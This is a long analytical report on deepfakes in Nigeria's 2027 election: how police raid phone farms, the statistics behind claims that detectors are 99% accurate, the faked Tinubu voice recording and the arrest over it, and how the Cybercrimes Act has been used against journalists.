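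Police can also identify a phone farm without deciding whether its posts are true. If one operator runs 50 accounts that pose as 50 different voters, the accounts are deceptive even if every message is accurate. This is an advantage for a force whose chief owes his job to one of the candidates, because officers can point to shared devices and login records instead of judging what an opposition politician said.

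Coordinated posting alone is not enough to justify a raid. A party may ask 50 volunteers to post the same slogan from their own accounts at eight in the evening, and from outside this can look much like a phone farm. Before entering a building, officers should have evidence from a platform or phone company that a few people control the accounts. A mistaken raid in January could take away a campaign's phones just before the vote.

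Police could apply the same standard of evidence to every phone farm they raid and still be partisan by raiding only those that work for the opposition. If police published the political content found in each raid and the evidence that led them there, outsiders could check whether they treat farms that support the president the same way.

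## The claim that detection tools are 99% accurate

Police can raid a phone farm without judging its posts, but they use a detector to help decide whether a recording is genuine. A wrong result could lead to a wrongful arrest or let a politician dismiss a real recording as fake.

The report by Ncube does not name a test behind the 99% figure, but tests of other detectors give some idea of how plausible it is. Even a tool that is 99% accurate could be wrong most of the time when it reports a fake.

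### How a detector works

A typical detector is a classifier, a program that here sorts files into real and fake. Developers start with a large collection of files whose origin they know. They feed each file to a neural network, which returns a number, and a training procedure adjusts the network slightly so that the number is closer to the right answer next time. After many rounds, the network sorts most of the collection correctly. Developers then test it on files they left out of training, because a network can do well on familiar files by memorising them.

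Developers don't have to specify which traces matter, and often don't know exactly which ones the network uses. Some traces are well understood. Many image generators work on a small grid and then enlarge it, which can leave regular patterns among neighbouring pixels. A face swap may leave a faint edge where the new face meets the original head. Some detectors have a generator rebuild the picture and compare the two versions, since generators tend to reproduce AI-made pictures more closely than photographs.

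Video detectors use the same traces in single frames, and others that appear only over time, such as flicker or lips that don't quite match the words. Audio detectors often convert a recording into a chart of its energy at each pitch over time. Synthetic speech can leave slight irregularities in that chart that a listener wouldn't hear.

In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) describe a commercial detector made by their company, BitMind. The detector reduces each picture to 384 by 384 pixels, runs it through four neural networks and combines their outputs into one score. For video, it normally samples about 16 frames from a clip, scores them in groups and gives more weight to the groups with the most confident scores.

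A detection tool labels a file as fake when the file's score is above a threshold that someone has set, such as 50%. Raising the threshold to 90% means that the tool wrongly flags fewer genuine files but misses more fakes. The right balance depends on the use. A newsroom deciding which clips to look at more closely can tolerate many false alarms, but a police officer deciding whom to arrest cannot.

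Lin, Lin and colleagues point out in *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) that ordinary users can't easily choose a threshold, because they would need a set of files they already know to be real or fake. A police unit could put together such a set, but Nigeria's police have not said whether they did, or what threshold they use.

Provenance records and watermarks rely on information added to a file, not on guesses about its origin from how it looks or sounds. A provenance record is information that a camera or editing program attaches to a file, with a digital signature that reveals later tampering. Content Credentials is the best-known standard. A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI company builds into its generator's output, and a matching program can check for it later.

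A watermark or attached record can be stronger evidence than a detector's score, but most files have neither. Apps often remove attached records when people share a file, and many generators add no watermark. An unmarked file may be real or fake, and Lin and colleagues warn that labelling schemes could falsely reassure people about unmarked material. A watermark must also survive any changes to the file before it reaches the listener, so *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025) tested watermarks and ordinary detectors under the same conditions, including background noise and several kinds of compression.

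### What the percentage could refer to

Accuracy combines two figures that matter separately. The detection rate is the share of fakes the tool flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine files it flags by mistake.

A seller could truthfully tell a police force that a tool catches more than 99% of fakes even if the tool is useless. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a freely available image detector called UFD, which flagged 99.9% of the fakes. It also flagged 99% of the genuine images, so its accuracy was only 63%.

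Accuracy can be misleading. If 1,000 of 100,000 files are fake, a program that labels every file genuine is 99% accurate but detects none of the fakes.

The 99% that AI or Not returned for the Ekiti turnout picture was a score for one file, not a measure of the tool's accuracy. The score would mean a 99% chance that the picture was fake only if about 99 of every 100 files with that score turned out to be fake. Engineers call such a tool well calibrated. BitMind's developers don't correct their scores for calibration after training, and Miyachi and Uys found that calibration got substantially worse on heavily altered and recompressed files. A confident score therefore deserves less trust when a clip has passed through several WhatsApp groups.

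### Why rare fakes produce many false alarms

Suppose police run 100,000 files through a detector that flags 99% of fakes and 1% of genuine files. If 1,000 of the files are fake, the tool flags 990 of them. It also flags 990 of the 99,000 genuine files. Half of the flagged files are therefore genuine, even though the tool is 99% accurate.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the checked files that are fake. With only 100 fakes among the 100,000 files, the same tool flags 99 fakes and 999 genuine files, so about ten of every eleven alarms are wrong. A weaker tool does much worse, as the last line of this table shows.

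| Fakes among 100,000 files | Detection rate | False positive rate | Fakes flagged | Genuine files flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 20% | 800 | 19,800 | 4% |

The general rule, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, is:

share of alarms that are right = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

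When fakes are rare, *b* is tiny and 1 − *b* is close to 1, so how far anyone can trust an alarm depends largely on the false positive rate. In the first case, raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add ten correct alarms, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove 891 wrong ones. Readers can't tell from a single accuracy figure whether a tool's errors are missed fakes or false alarms.

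Nobody knows the base rate of deepfakes in Nigerian election material, and the handful of checks from Ekiti can't be used to estimate it. The rate would probably be low in a random sample of everything Nigerians share about the election, since most of what people forward is text, ordinary photographs and real video.

### Tests on material from social media

The main reason to doubt that a detector would be 99% accurate in Nigeria is that detectors have been much less accurate in tests on material that people actually share. Chandra and colleagues collected files that people had flagged in 2024 as possibly AI-made, either on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. It covers 52 languages, but nearly 79% of the material is in English.

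A team of seven people labelled the files by finding original sources, reading fact-checks and examining the files for signs of AI. They left out any file they couldn't classify. When the team's leader rechecked a sample, the leader's labels differed from the originals for 6.6% to 9% of files, depending on the medium. Most of these disagreements were about whether a file could be classified at all, but for 2.1% of the videos one person had said real and the other fake. Some of the labels are probably wrong, so even a perfect detector might have scored only about 98% on the videos.

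The testers tried 22 commercial models from companies including Hive, Reality Defender and AI or Not. The best scores were 78% on video, 89% on audio and 86% on images. The audio figure may be too high, because the team had used commercial detectors to help label some recordings whose source it couldn't find. The other published figures for the best video tool imply that it flagged about 77% of the fakes and 21% of the genuine videos. Those rates are close to those of the weaker tool in the table, which has 19,800 false alarms.

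The freely available detectors did far worse. The testers compared them by AUC, which measures how well a tool's scores separate fakes from genuine files across all possible thresholds. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AASIST, an audio detector, scored 1.00 on its developers' original test material but 0.43 on the new recordings.

Lin and colleagues tested detection tools on 232 images and 173 videos, mostly about American politics, that people had posted on social media between 2018 and September 2025. Ten outside annotators labelled the files, and researchers who specialise in political deepfakes then reviewed every file that the annotators hadn't largely agreed was fake. The best commercial tool for images, Reality Defender, classified 93.5% of them correctly. AI or Not, which Nigerian fact-checkers used in Ekiti, scored 89% on images and 75% on videos.

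These figures look better than they are because most of the files were fake. A program that labelled everything fake would have scored about 86% on the images and 82% on the videos. Five of the nine commercial image tools and all three video tools scored lower.

The percentages for AI or Not imply that it wrongly flagged only one of the 32 genuine images, which is some reassurance about the Ekiti check, but 19 of the 32 genuine video clips. The sample is too small to give an exact false positive rate, but a tool with a true rate of 1% would essentially never make 19 mistakes in 32 tries. If the police use one product for both pictures and video, they can infer little about its performance on video from a good result on pictures.

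BitMind has published more recent figures for the April 2026 version of its detector. On Chandra and colleagues' dataset, its AUC was 0.915 for images and 0.822 for video, slightly ahead of the best commercial tools in the original test. With the threshold set to wrongly flag only 1% of genuine videos, it caught 24% of the fake ones. At those rates, 100,000 videos that included 1,000 fakes would produce 240 correct alarms and 990 false ones, and 760 fakes would be missed. BitMind has an incentive to make its own product look good, so such a poor figure is more believable coming from the company itself.

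Miyachi and Uys think the main problem is that detectors go out of date. Developers train a detector on the generators that exist at the time, and new generators leave different traces. BitMind tries to address this with a continuous competition in which some participants supply new fakes and others submit detectors to catch them. Its newer versions raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video on files from generators that the older version had not been trained on. If the police bought a tool in 2025 and never updated it, even a sound 99% result from that year would be weak evidence of how well it detects fakes made in January 2027.

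### Compressed files

WhatsApp shrinks pictures and videos before sending them, and stores voice notes in Opus, a format that saves space by discarding sound that people are unlikely to notice. Detectors often depend on this kind of fine detail. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) explains that JPEG compression, the usual method for photographs, changes pixel values and adds digital artefacts. Genuine pictures then contain artefacts too, so detectors have more difficulty telling them from fakes.

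No known test used files that had actually been sent through WhatsApp. Researchers usually imitate the effect by compressing files themselves, and their results vary widely. *SynthForensics* (2026) reports the largest losses. When very heavy compression was applied to a set built around YouTube videos, the leading face-based detectors lost 25 to 40 points of AUC on a 100-point scale. Detectors performed far better on a set built around laboratory recordings, so a test that uses only clean studio footage could miss most of the problem.

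*Celeb-DF++* (2025) reports much smaller average drops for whole videos, of 2.2% under strong compression and 7.5% under very strong compression. This may be partly because the average includes poor detectors. *SynthForensics* found that compression did not worsen the results of three tools that were already close to chance, because those results could hardly get worse.

A detector's results can therefore be stable under compression and still be poor. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) covers real pictures in which AI has altered one area. Compression made almost no difference to the results, but the best detector's AUC was only 0.68 even without it. A doctored photograph of a politician may well be of this type.

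*Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025) reports average accuracies between 59% and 68% for four detectors, published from 2019 to 2022, on pictures that had been repeatedly uploaded and downloaded. The detectors are old and the test pictures came mainly from an older type of generator, so a good product bought in 2026 should do better. The figures mostly show the risk of a police force using free software that nobody has updated for years.

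Recent detectors do seem to perform better. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (November 2026) describes a video detector that kept useful evidence after several common kinds of compression, although all the settings for re-encoding video were much milder than the harshest in *SynthForensics*. *TwinD*, from the same month, compares a new face detector with five others on 19 collections of files after compression, blurring, added noise and shrinking. The new detector came first every time. Its developers trained it on compressed and blurred files only, so it performed comparatively well even on noisy and shrunken files, which were absent from its training. But coming first among six tools doesn't establish that its error rate is low enough for police work.

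BitMind's own results fall between these extremes. On one collection of images, its detector's AUC was 0.936 for the originals, 0.855 after JPEG compression and 0.799 after the testers shrank the images. The tool would help police check forwarded pictures, but it would make many more errors than it would on the original files.

Detection tools can't give a usable answer for some files. *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, from the human rights group WITNESS, reports that a team of experts who analyse suspected deepfakes for the group couldn't get reliable results in 36% of cases. The reasons included poor-quality files and training data that didn't represent the people or places shown. How a tester treats such files can change an accuracy figure considerably. If a tool rejects 36 of 100 files and correctly labels 63 of the other 64, its maker can leave out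 the rejected files and report 98% accuracy, although a police officer would have received a correct answer for only 63 of the 100.

### Nigerian faces, accents and languages

A detector trained mostly on Americans may make more mistakes with Nigerians, but there is little direct evidence either way. Chandra and colleagues estimated from a sample that 9.2% of their images and videos showed Black people. They found no significant link between skin colour and errors in image detection. But they cautioned that the image detectors they examined were so inaccurate overall that they could have missed a real difference, so their result doesn't show that detectors work equally well on Nigerian faces.

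Accents pose a similar problem for audio. *IndieFake Dataset* (Kumar, Verma and More, 2025) presents 27 hours of real and fake speech from 50 Indian speakers of English. It reports that detectors trained on standard collections struggle with speech from other linguistic and cultural settings, and that its recordings were harder for detectors than a widely used set of clips gathered online. Nigerian English has its own rhythms and vowels, so a similar drop in accuracy is plausible, though nobody appears to have measured it.

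Chandra and colleagues found that accuracy was about 7% lower for speech in other languages than for English, even after they had retrained the detectors on part of their own collection. That figure is an average across dozens of languages, and the differences between individual languages could be much bigger.

In *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) tested 11 publicly available detectors language by language, using 2,732 hours of synthetic speech they had produced in 66 languages. They first set each detector's threshold so that, on existing collections, it flagged real speech as fake at the same rate as it missed fake speech. They then kept that threshold for every new language, much as a police force might use a foreign product with its factory settings.

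Swahili was the only language native to sub-Saharan Africa in the test, which included no Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo or Nigerian Pidgin. Individual detectors caught from 0.2% to 99.6% of the Swahili fakes. The detector with the highest score had wrongly flagged about 41% of genuine speech in the existing collections, so it may label a great deal of speech as fake. The new collection contained only synthetic recordings, so Borodin and colleagues couldn't measure how often any of the detectors would wrongly flag a real Swahili speaker.

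Detectors don't always do better in English than in African languages. In the same test, the middle-ranking detector caught 28% of the Swahili fakes and only 13% of the English ones. The English recordings came from four speech generators and the Swahili from one, which may account for much of the difference. But the detectors varied so widely that a buyer can't assume a tool will work in a given language without testing it.

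Nigerian fact-checkers already report difficulties with detection tools. Ugbede, the DUBAWA editor, told Techpoint Africa that detectors cannot adapt to local languages or to code-switching, which is common in Nigeria, where a speaker may start a sentence in English and finish it in Pidgin or Yoruba. Mayowa Tijani, a fact-checker at the news site TheCable, said that checking audio depends heavily on people because few developers are building tools for it. He also expects AI to produce forged result sheets with realistic handwriting, which a detector designed for faces or voices would not catch.

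Research on speech recognition offers some indirect support. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised Speech Models on Multilingual Nigerian Speech* found that general speech models transcribed Nigerian languages much less accurately than widely studied languages until researchers trained the models further. Transcription is a different task from detecting a cloned voice, but many audio detectors are built on these general models. If a model represents Hausa poorly, a detector built on it may have less information for identifying cloned Hausa speech.

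Techsoma Africa describes YarnGPT, a Nigerian service that generates speech in Nigerian English, Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Pidgin for audiobooks, dubbing and similar uses. Someone who wants to make a fake in one of these languages therefore doesn't have to wait for foreign companies. Services like this would also make it fairly easy to build a proper test of detection tools. The speech recognition researchers used 158 hours of recordings in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. A university could combine similar recordings with synthetic speech in the same languages, compress both and measure the tools' errors. Pidgin would need its own recordings.

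### The best case for the police figure

The police's 99% figure may come from a real test. Detectors often do extremely well on particular test collections. The BitMind version that scored 0.822 on social media videos scored 0.9985 on Celeb-DF v2, a standard collection of face-swap videos. If the police or a supplier tested a tool on a similar collection, a result of 99% would not be surprising.

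The figure could also come from an advertisement. Lin and colleagues note that several companies claim more than 98% or 99% accuracy, while four of the tools they tested were right less than 65% of the time. The companies may be accurately quoting results from easier material. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025) says that most available test collections still rely on older types of fakes and cover few of the generators that people now use.

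Independent tests are biased in the other direction. Chandra and colleagues used files that people had flagged because they were unsure about them, so the files include few obvious fakes or uncontroversial family videos. Jeffery Otoibhi, a Nigerian doctor and AI engineer, told Techpoint Africa that viewers can spot many of the AI videos on Facebook and WhatsApp within a few seconds. Many of those are probably easier for a detector too. Its accuracy could therefore be higher on everything that reaches the police than on the hard cases alone, although the police most need help with the hard cases.

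The police can also avoid much of the base-rate problem by testing only suspicious files. The worst results in the table come from scanning a huge number of mostly genuine files. If investigators examine 1,000 suspicious files and half are fake, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate will flag 495 fakes and five genuine files, so about 99% of its flags will be correct. This calculation optimistically assumes that the tool works as well on suspicious files as on ordinary ones, but it shows why detectors can be useful.

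Large-scale scanning can also be worthwhile if people review the results. In the first case in the table, the tool would flag 1,980 of the 100,000 files, including 990 of the 1,000 fakes, so reviewers could focus on about 2% of the material. On election day, that might let a team find a forged announcement in the morning rather than after the polls close.

The review has to involve more than watching or listening again. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, asked 529 people to pick out fake speech in English or Mandarin, and they spotted it only 73% of the time. Showing people examples beforehand helped only slightly. Speech generators have improved a great deal since. A reviewer will do better by looking for evidence outside the file, such as an earlier version, the full recording of a speech, or a witness who was in the room. A Nigerian reviewer may also notice that a speaker has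 used the wrong greeting or mispronounced the name of his own town, mistakes that a detector trained on foreign speech may miss.

The tool doesn't need to be 99% accurate when used this way. One that caught 80% of fakes could still save time, as long as nobody treated its result as proof or assumed that the files it didn't flag were genuine. The police claim would be much more worrying if officers made arrests based on a score.

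### What the police would have to publish

Before anyone could check the claim, the police would have to name the tool and its version and say what the 99% measures. If it is accuracy, they should also publish the detection rate and the false positive rate, separately for images, video and audio. A tool could score 99% overall on a test made up mainly of easy images and still do poorly on voice notes.

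Readers would need to know who ran the test and when, how many real and fake files it contained, where the files came from, and how the testers knew which were fake. The testers should confirm that the tool's developers hadn't used the same files for training. The police should also report the threshold for labelling a file fake and the number of files for which the tool gave no answer.

A tool can score 99% on a small test by luck. If it wrongly flags one of 100 genuine files, its true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 5,000 of 99,000 genuine files, instead of 990 at 1%. Ten errors in 1,000 genuine files would narrow the plausible range to roughly 0.5% to 1.8%.

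Test files should resemble those that Nigerians share. *TRIED*, which Anlen and Wojciak (2025) wrote for WITNESS, proposes standards for detectors because they so often perform poorly outside the laboratory, especially in poorer countries. Under these standards, testers should use low-resolution, compressed, noisy and multilingual material from messaging apps and social media, and tools should give results that people without technical training can understand (WITNESS, 2025). Tests for Nigeria should therefore include voice notes in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo, Pidgin and Nigerian English, with enough genuine recordings in each to measure false positives.

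Results from actual use would be even more informative. The police could publish how many files they have checked, how many the tool flagged, and how many of those turned out to be fake after investigators had looked for other evidence. They should also recheck a random sample of the files the tool passed as genuine, to estimate how many fakes it missed. If officers have acted against anyone after a detector's result, the public needs to know what other evidence they had.

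The police might reasonably object that too much detail would help people who make fakes, but researchers have already found ways to deal with this. Chandra and colleagues give their collection only to people who can show that they work on detection or at a research institution. BitMind has published the software it used for its evaluation and lets outsiders test the same version of the detector. Nigeria's police could let a university test the tool on files that neither the police nor the supplier had seen. The university could then publish the error rates for each language and type of file while keeping the files private.

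## The faked voice of President Tinubu and the law behind the arrest

In June 2026, five months before the phone-farm announcement, Nigerian police arrested a man over a faked recording of President Tinubu. The president's spokesman had already publicly accused someone else, wrongly, of spreading it. In such a case, police would most likely use the Cybercrimes Act, which they have also used to detain journalists for reporting on corruption.

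### How the recording spread

On 26 May 2026 Martins Otse, an online commentator known as VeryDarkMan, posted an Instagram video in which he played a clip from Tinubu's last campaign. In the clip, Tinubu promised electricity and told Nigerians not to vote for him a second time if he failed to deliver it. The next day a version appeared on TikTok in which someone had kept the opening of Otse's video but replaced the campaign clip with three voice notes in what sounded like Tinubu's voice, so that Otse seemed to be reacting to a leak.

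Dubawa's *The truth behind VDM’s purported voice note linked to President Tinubu* (2026) reports that the voice said Tinubu would win the election whatever happened, and that Peter Obi had refused to step down for him. It said Tinubu would make sure insecurity hit the south-east, Obi's home region, harder, and that he didn't want to end the insecurity, because his party needed it to raise money for elections.

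The TikTok account, RATEL TV, did not belong to Otse. Its post had only 211 likes and 25 shares two days later, but copies had reached Facebook, X and WhatsApp, so those numbers don't reflect its full audience.

An X user shared the clip and blamed Otse. Bayo Onanuga, Tinubu's special adviser on information and strategy, then wrote that Otse "needs to face the weight of the law" for spreading fake audio. The ICIR's *Presidency threatens legal action against VDM over alleged Tinubu audio* repeated the mistake, reporting that Otse had played the recording and asked his followers to judge it. Its later *Presidency goofs, falsely accuses VDM over doctored ‘Tinubu audio’* explained how someone had altered his video.

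Otse's lawyers said, correctly, that a simple look at his verified accounts would have cleared him, because the original video was still on Instagram. A deepfake detector would not have prevented the error. It might have rated the voice as fake, which Onanuga already believed, but it could not have identified who added the voice to the video.

The false accusation that Otse shared the recording still circulates despite the correction. It appears in Development Diaries' *Nigeria Wants to Fight AI Deepfakes Before 2027*, an article on the gaps in Nigerian law, and in *AI-Generated Deepfake Audio Sparks Political Controversy in Nigeria*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor.

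### The evidence that it was fake

The presidency called the recording fabricated, but it would have had reason to say so even if the voice were real, so Dubawa's check is better evidence. Dubawa ran each voice note through a tool from the company Hiya that scores authenticity out of 100, where a low score suggests a fake. The notes scored 45, 2 and 48. A different tool rated the combined audio 25% authentic and labelled it a "potential deepfake".

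Only the score of 2 is clear, since 45 and 48 are close to the middle. Dubawa therefore ran two genuine speeches by Tinubu through the Hiya tool, a test that fact-checkers don't often do. The speeches scored 97 and 77, well above the voice notes. But the speeches came from television broadcasts, while the voice notes had passed through a video edit and at least one upload. Poor sound alone can lower a score, so a fairer comparison would put a genuine speech through the same steps.

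The checkers also listened to the audio and heard fast, smooth speech with no pauses for breath, unlike Tinubu's usual delivery. Dubawa treated the second tool's written summary as confirming this, but the summary listed "unnatural pauses", so it did not simply confirm what they had heard. The break in one voice note is more persuasive, because the voice stops partway through a word in the sentence about Obi and then continues in a different tone and pitch.

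Otse's original video proves that someone inserted the voice notes, but they could have come from a genuine leak rather than AI. However, nobody is known to have released the recordings outside the doctored video or explained how they leaked. That, along with the cut-off word and the detector results, makes it very likely that they are fake.

### The arrest in Benin City

Onanuga announced the arrest on 4 June, eight days after the clip appeared. According to The ICIR's *Police arrest suspect behind fake Tinubu AI audio, says Presidency*, he said a "crack team" working for the Inspector-General had arrested Ifechukwu Dennis in Benin City, in the southern state of Edo. He stated as fact that Dennis "originated the fake voice".

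Unnamed sources gave the broadcaster Arise a more cautious account. They said a technology expert helping the authorities had traced the recording, and that investigators alleged Dennis had "created or distributed" it, Rubyjeana reported in *Police Arrest Suspect Over Alleged AI Voice Note Impersonating Tinubu*. Login records from TikTok could identify who uploaded a clip, but investigators would need different evidence to show who made the voice, such as the unedited audio on a suspect's computer or his account with a voice-cloning service.

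Vanguard (2026) reported that the police would issue a statement. Six months later, there was no public sign of a statement, a charge, a court appearance or a forensic report. It is also unclear whether Dennis is still in custody, and the reports of his arrest do not include his side. He remains a suspect, and the public case against him consists of a post by the president's spokesman and remarks from anonymous sources.

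Onanuga is a candidate's spokesman and had named the wrong person a week earlier. He may be right this time, but the police have good reason to publish their own account. On the same day, he announced a second arrest, of a man who had written what Onanuga called an "alarming post" about security in Abuja. He said the arrest sent a message to "reckless users" of social media, but under Nigerian law the offence of sending false messages requires more than recklessness.

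### Section 24 before and after the reform

The police have not said which law they used against Dennis. The most likely is section 24 of the Cybercrimes Act, headed "cyberstalking". Police in Rivers State threatened to use that section in July 2026 over an AI-generated kidnapping hoax, as Opanuga reported in *Police Expose AI-Generated Rivers Kidnapping Hoax*.

The section has a legitimate purpose, since victims of online stalking can suffer long-term trauma, job loss and suicide, as *Cyberstalking in Nigeria* (Nwafor, 2024) reports. But the 2015 version also covered much milder messages. It banned sending something the sender "knows to be false" to cause "annoyance, inconvenience", insult or various other harms, according to *How Nigeria’s cybercrime law is being used*, an article by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press-freedom group in New York. A separate part of the section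 covered offensive, obscene or menacing messages, whether or not they were false, as Mondaq's *The Law of Cyberstalking in Nigeria* explains.

The court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), a regional bloc that includes Nigeria, ruled against section 24 twice. In *Laws and Rights Awareness Initiatives v. Federal Republic of Nigeria* (2020), the judges found that Nigeria's adoption of the section violated the right to free expression in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights and in the United Nations' main treaty on civil rights. They told Nigeria to repeal or amend the law. They dismissed the plaintiff's other claims for lack of evidence, TheNigeriaLawyer (2020) reported.

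The Socio-Economic Rights and Accountability Project (SERAP), a Nigerian campaign group, won a second case on 25 March 2022. The ruling meant Nigeria could not lawfully leave the section as it was, but accounts of the order differ. Media Foundation for West Africa's *ECOWAS Court orders Nigeria to align its cybercrime law* says the court told Nigeria to amend the law. SERAP's *CTC of Judgment by ECOWAS Court Prohibiting Prosecution for ‘Cyberstalking’* says it ordered the government to delete the section.

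Tinubu signed the National Assembly's *Cybercrimes (Prohibition, Prevention, etc) (Amendment) Act, 2024* in February 2024. Two court rulings had required the change, although the Act's stated purpose is only to "insert some consequential words that were inadvertently omitted". The amendment considerably narrowed the offence of sending false messages but left other parts of section 24 unchanged.

| Offence in section 24 | What the law covers | Penalty |
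|---|---|---|
| False messages, 2015 wording | A message the sender knows to be false, sent to cause annoyance, inconvenience, insult, danger or other listed harms | Up to three years in prison, a fine of up to ₦7 million, or both |
| False messages, since February 2024 | A message the sender knows to be false, sent to cause a breakdown of law and order or a threat to life | Still up to three years in prison |
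| Harassment causing fear, unchanged in 2024 | A message meant to harass someone that puts them in fear of death, violence or bodily harm | Ten years in prison or a fine of at least ₦25 million |

*3 Nigerian journalists detained on cybercrime allegations, despite reform* gives the narrower wording and CPJ's warning that the change still left journalists at risk of arrest. SERAP returned to the ECOWAS court in January 2025 to challenge the amended section, according to Nairametrics' *SERAP asks ECOWAS Court to repeal Section 24 of Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act* (2025). There is no public sign of a judgment.

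### What a prosecutor would have to prove

To convict someone of sending the Tinubu recording under the amended wording, a prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant sent it, knew it was false, and meant it to cause a breakdown of law and order or a threat to life.

Falsity should be the easiest element to prove. Tinubu could testify that he never said the words, and an expert could explain the abrupt change of pitch. A court should not rely on a detector score alone, given detectors' error rates on compressed audio. To prove who sent the recording, the prosecutor would need records from TikTok, a phone company or a seized device. Proof that the defendant also made the voice would nearly establish knowledge, because someone who has typed words for a cloning program to speak knows that Tinubu didn't say them.

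Purpose is much harder to prove. A prosecutor could point to the line about making insecurity worse in the south-east, which might be meant to provoke people there. The defence could reply that the maker wanted Tinubu to lose votes, or wanted to attract viewers to a TikTok account, and that neither is an attempt to cause disorder. Under the 2015 wording this argument would hardly have mattered, since an intention to insult the president was enough. The reform therefore gives people accused of making political deepfakes a real defence, if their case reaches trial.

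Prosecutors may prefer a charge under older laws that avoids the problem, like those used in a 2026 fraud case. A Lagos businessman allegedly took ₦230 million from investors using an AI-cloned image of Obi, and prosecutors charged him with conspiracy, stealing and obtaining money by false pretences, according to Arise News' *Court Remands Lagos Businessman Over N230m Forex Scam*. In that case, they need to show that victims lost money because of a lie, and it matters little whether the lie involved AI. The Tinubu recording has no such victim, so the prosecutor would have to rely on laws about speech.

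### Makers and people who share

The offence of sending false messages requires the sender to know that the message is false. A woman who forwards the voice notes to her family because she believes them should therefore not be guilty. Someone who recognises the fake and forwards it to start a riot could be guilty, even though he didn't make it. For this offence, Development Diaries overstates the problem when it argues that the Cybercrimes Act does not clearly distinguish someone who makes a deepfake from someone who shares it in good faith.

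The offence is sending a message, so a person who clones Tinubu's voice and keeps the file has not committed it. If he gives the file to a friend who posts it, a prosecutor could argue that he helped or conspired with the friend, which is a separate offence under section 27 of the Act.

The article is more convincing about what happens before trial. Police can arrest someone on suspicion, and a person who honestly believed a recording may spend days in a cell before anyone examines what he knew. In an official warning, the Rivers police told the public not to create, share or amplify "unverified reports" as well as AI-generated images that could mislead people. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't distinguish between sharing something unverified and sharing something one knows to be false. A cautious reader might conclude that it is safer not to discuss a disputed recording, even to ask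 whether it is real.

### Election law and AI

Section 123 of Nigeria's Electoral Act 2022 makes false and misleading statements about a candidate's character a separate offence, punishable by a ₦100,000 fine, six months in prison or both, TechCabal reported in August 2025. It is unclear whether the same terms apply to the 2027 vote.

This offence fits the Tinubu recording better than cyberstalking does. The voice notes attacked a presidential contender's character by making him appear to admit that he profits from insecurity, and the prosecutor might not need to prove any plan to cause disorder. But the fine was worth only about US$65, a trivial sum for a well-funded campaign. Six months in prison would be severe for a teenager who made a clip as a joke.

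Nigerian election law had no provisions specific to AI in August 2025, according to TechCabal. After the Otse affair, Development Diaries also found that Nigeria had no comprehensive framework for AI election content. In the Philippines, by contrast, the electoral body told candidates in the May 2025 elections to disclose their use of AI in campaign material and treated deepfakes as an offence.

Two other measures deal with digital services more broadly. The legal publisher Chambers and Partners describes a Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, which was still before the National Assembly, and a code of practice from the National Information Technology Development Agency, under which online platforms should address disinformation. The code is aimed at companies such as Meta and TikTok, so it does not cover what voters may share or when police may arrest them.

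### Arrests of journalists

Authorities detained at least three journalists over alleged cybercrimes between August and November 2025, according to CPJ. Police arrested Azuka Ogujiuba, who runs a news site, twice in August. She told CPJ she was arrested for publishing a court injunction about a disputed land sale. Police released her after she took the article down and wrote an apology. Sodeeq Atanda of the Foundation for Investigative Journalism (FIJ) spent 11 hours in detention in Ekiti after a university vice-chancellor complained about a report of alleged sexual harassment.

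The third was Tega Oghenedoro, who publishes the site Secret Reporters under the name Fejiro Oliver. Police arrested him in Abuja in September and flew him to Delta State. Prosecutors accused him of writing Facebook posts that called the state's governor incompetent and alleged rigging. A court granted bail of ₦15 million, but he could not raise the money and stayed in custody. An Ekiti police spokesman defended questioning journalists, calling it a constitutional power.

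Prosecutors charged six journalists under the Act between the reform and November 2025, CPJ (2025) found. A year later, the group counted at least 15 whom authorities had detained or charged (*Nigeria Remands FIJ Founder Fisayo Soyombo As Reporter Daniel Ojukwu Remains Detained*, 2026). It had counted at least 25 prosecutions in the nearly nine years before the reform. Prosecutions continued after the reform, but these counts can't show whether they became more or less frequent, because the 15 include people who were never charged.

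The case of Fisayo Soyombo, who founded FIJ, shows how prosecutors can avoid the narrower wording. In 2023 and 2024, FIJ reported suspected irregularities in the office of Adejoke Orelope-Adefulire, a presidential aide. One allegation, according to ThisDay's *Cybercrimes Act as Weapon Against Journalism* (2026), was that her office had paid a restaurant ₦147 million to build classrooms. She complained to the police, who arrested the reporter, Daniel Ojukwu, in May 2024. They held him for four days in Lagos without outside contact and five more at the police cybercrime centre in Abuja.

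Prosecutors brought 12 counts, which they later cut to five. All five are for harassment, an offence that the 2024 amendment left unchanged. Prosecutors allege that FIJ published the articles to harass Orelope-Adefulire by making her afraid of being killed or hurt. An article about payments to a restaurant seems unlikely to do that. The charge carries ten years in prison, more than three times the maximum for sending a false message to cause disorder.

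Muiz Banire defended the charges in November, when CPJ identified him as Orelope-Adefulire's lawyer. "Let them show you that what they published about my client is correct," he said in *Nigerian Court Detains Journalist Daniel Ojukwu On Cybercrime Charges* (2026). In a criminal case, however, the prosecutor has to prove the journalists guilty. By December CPJ described Banire as a lead counsel for the prosecution. If both descriptions are right, the complainant's lawyer was helping to prosecute the reporters who had investigated her.

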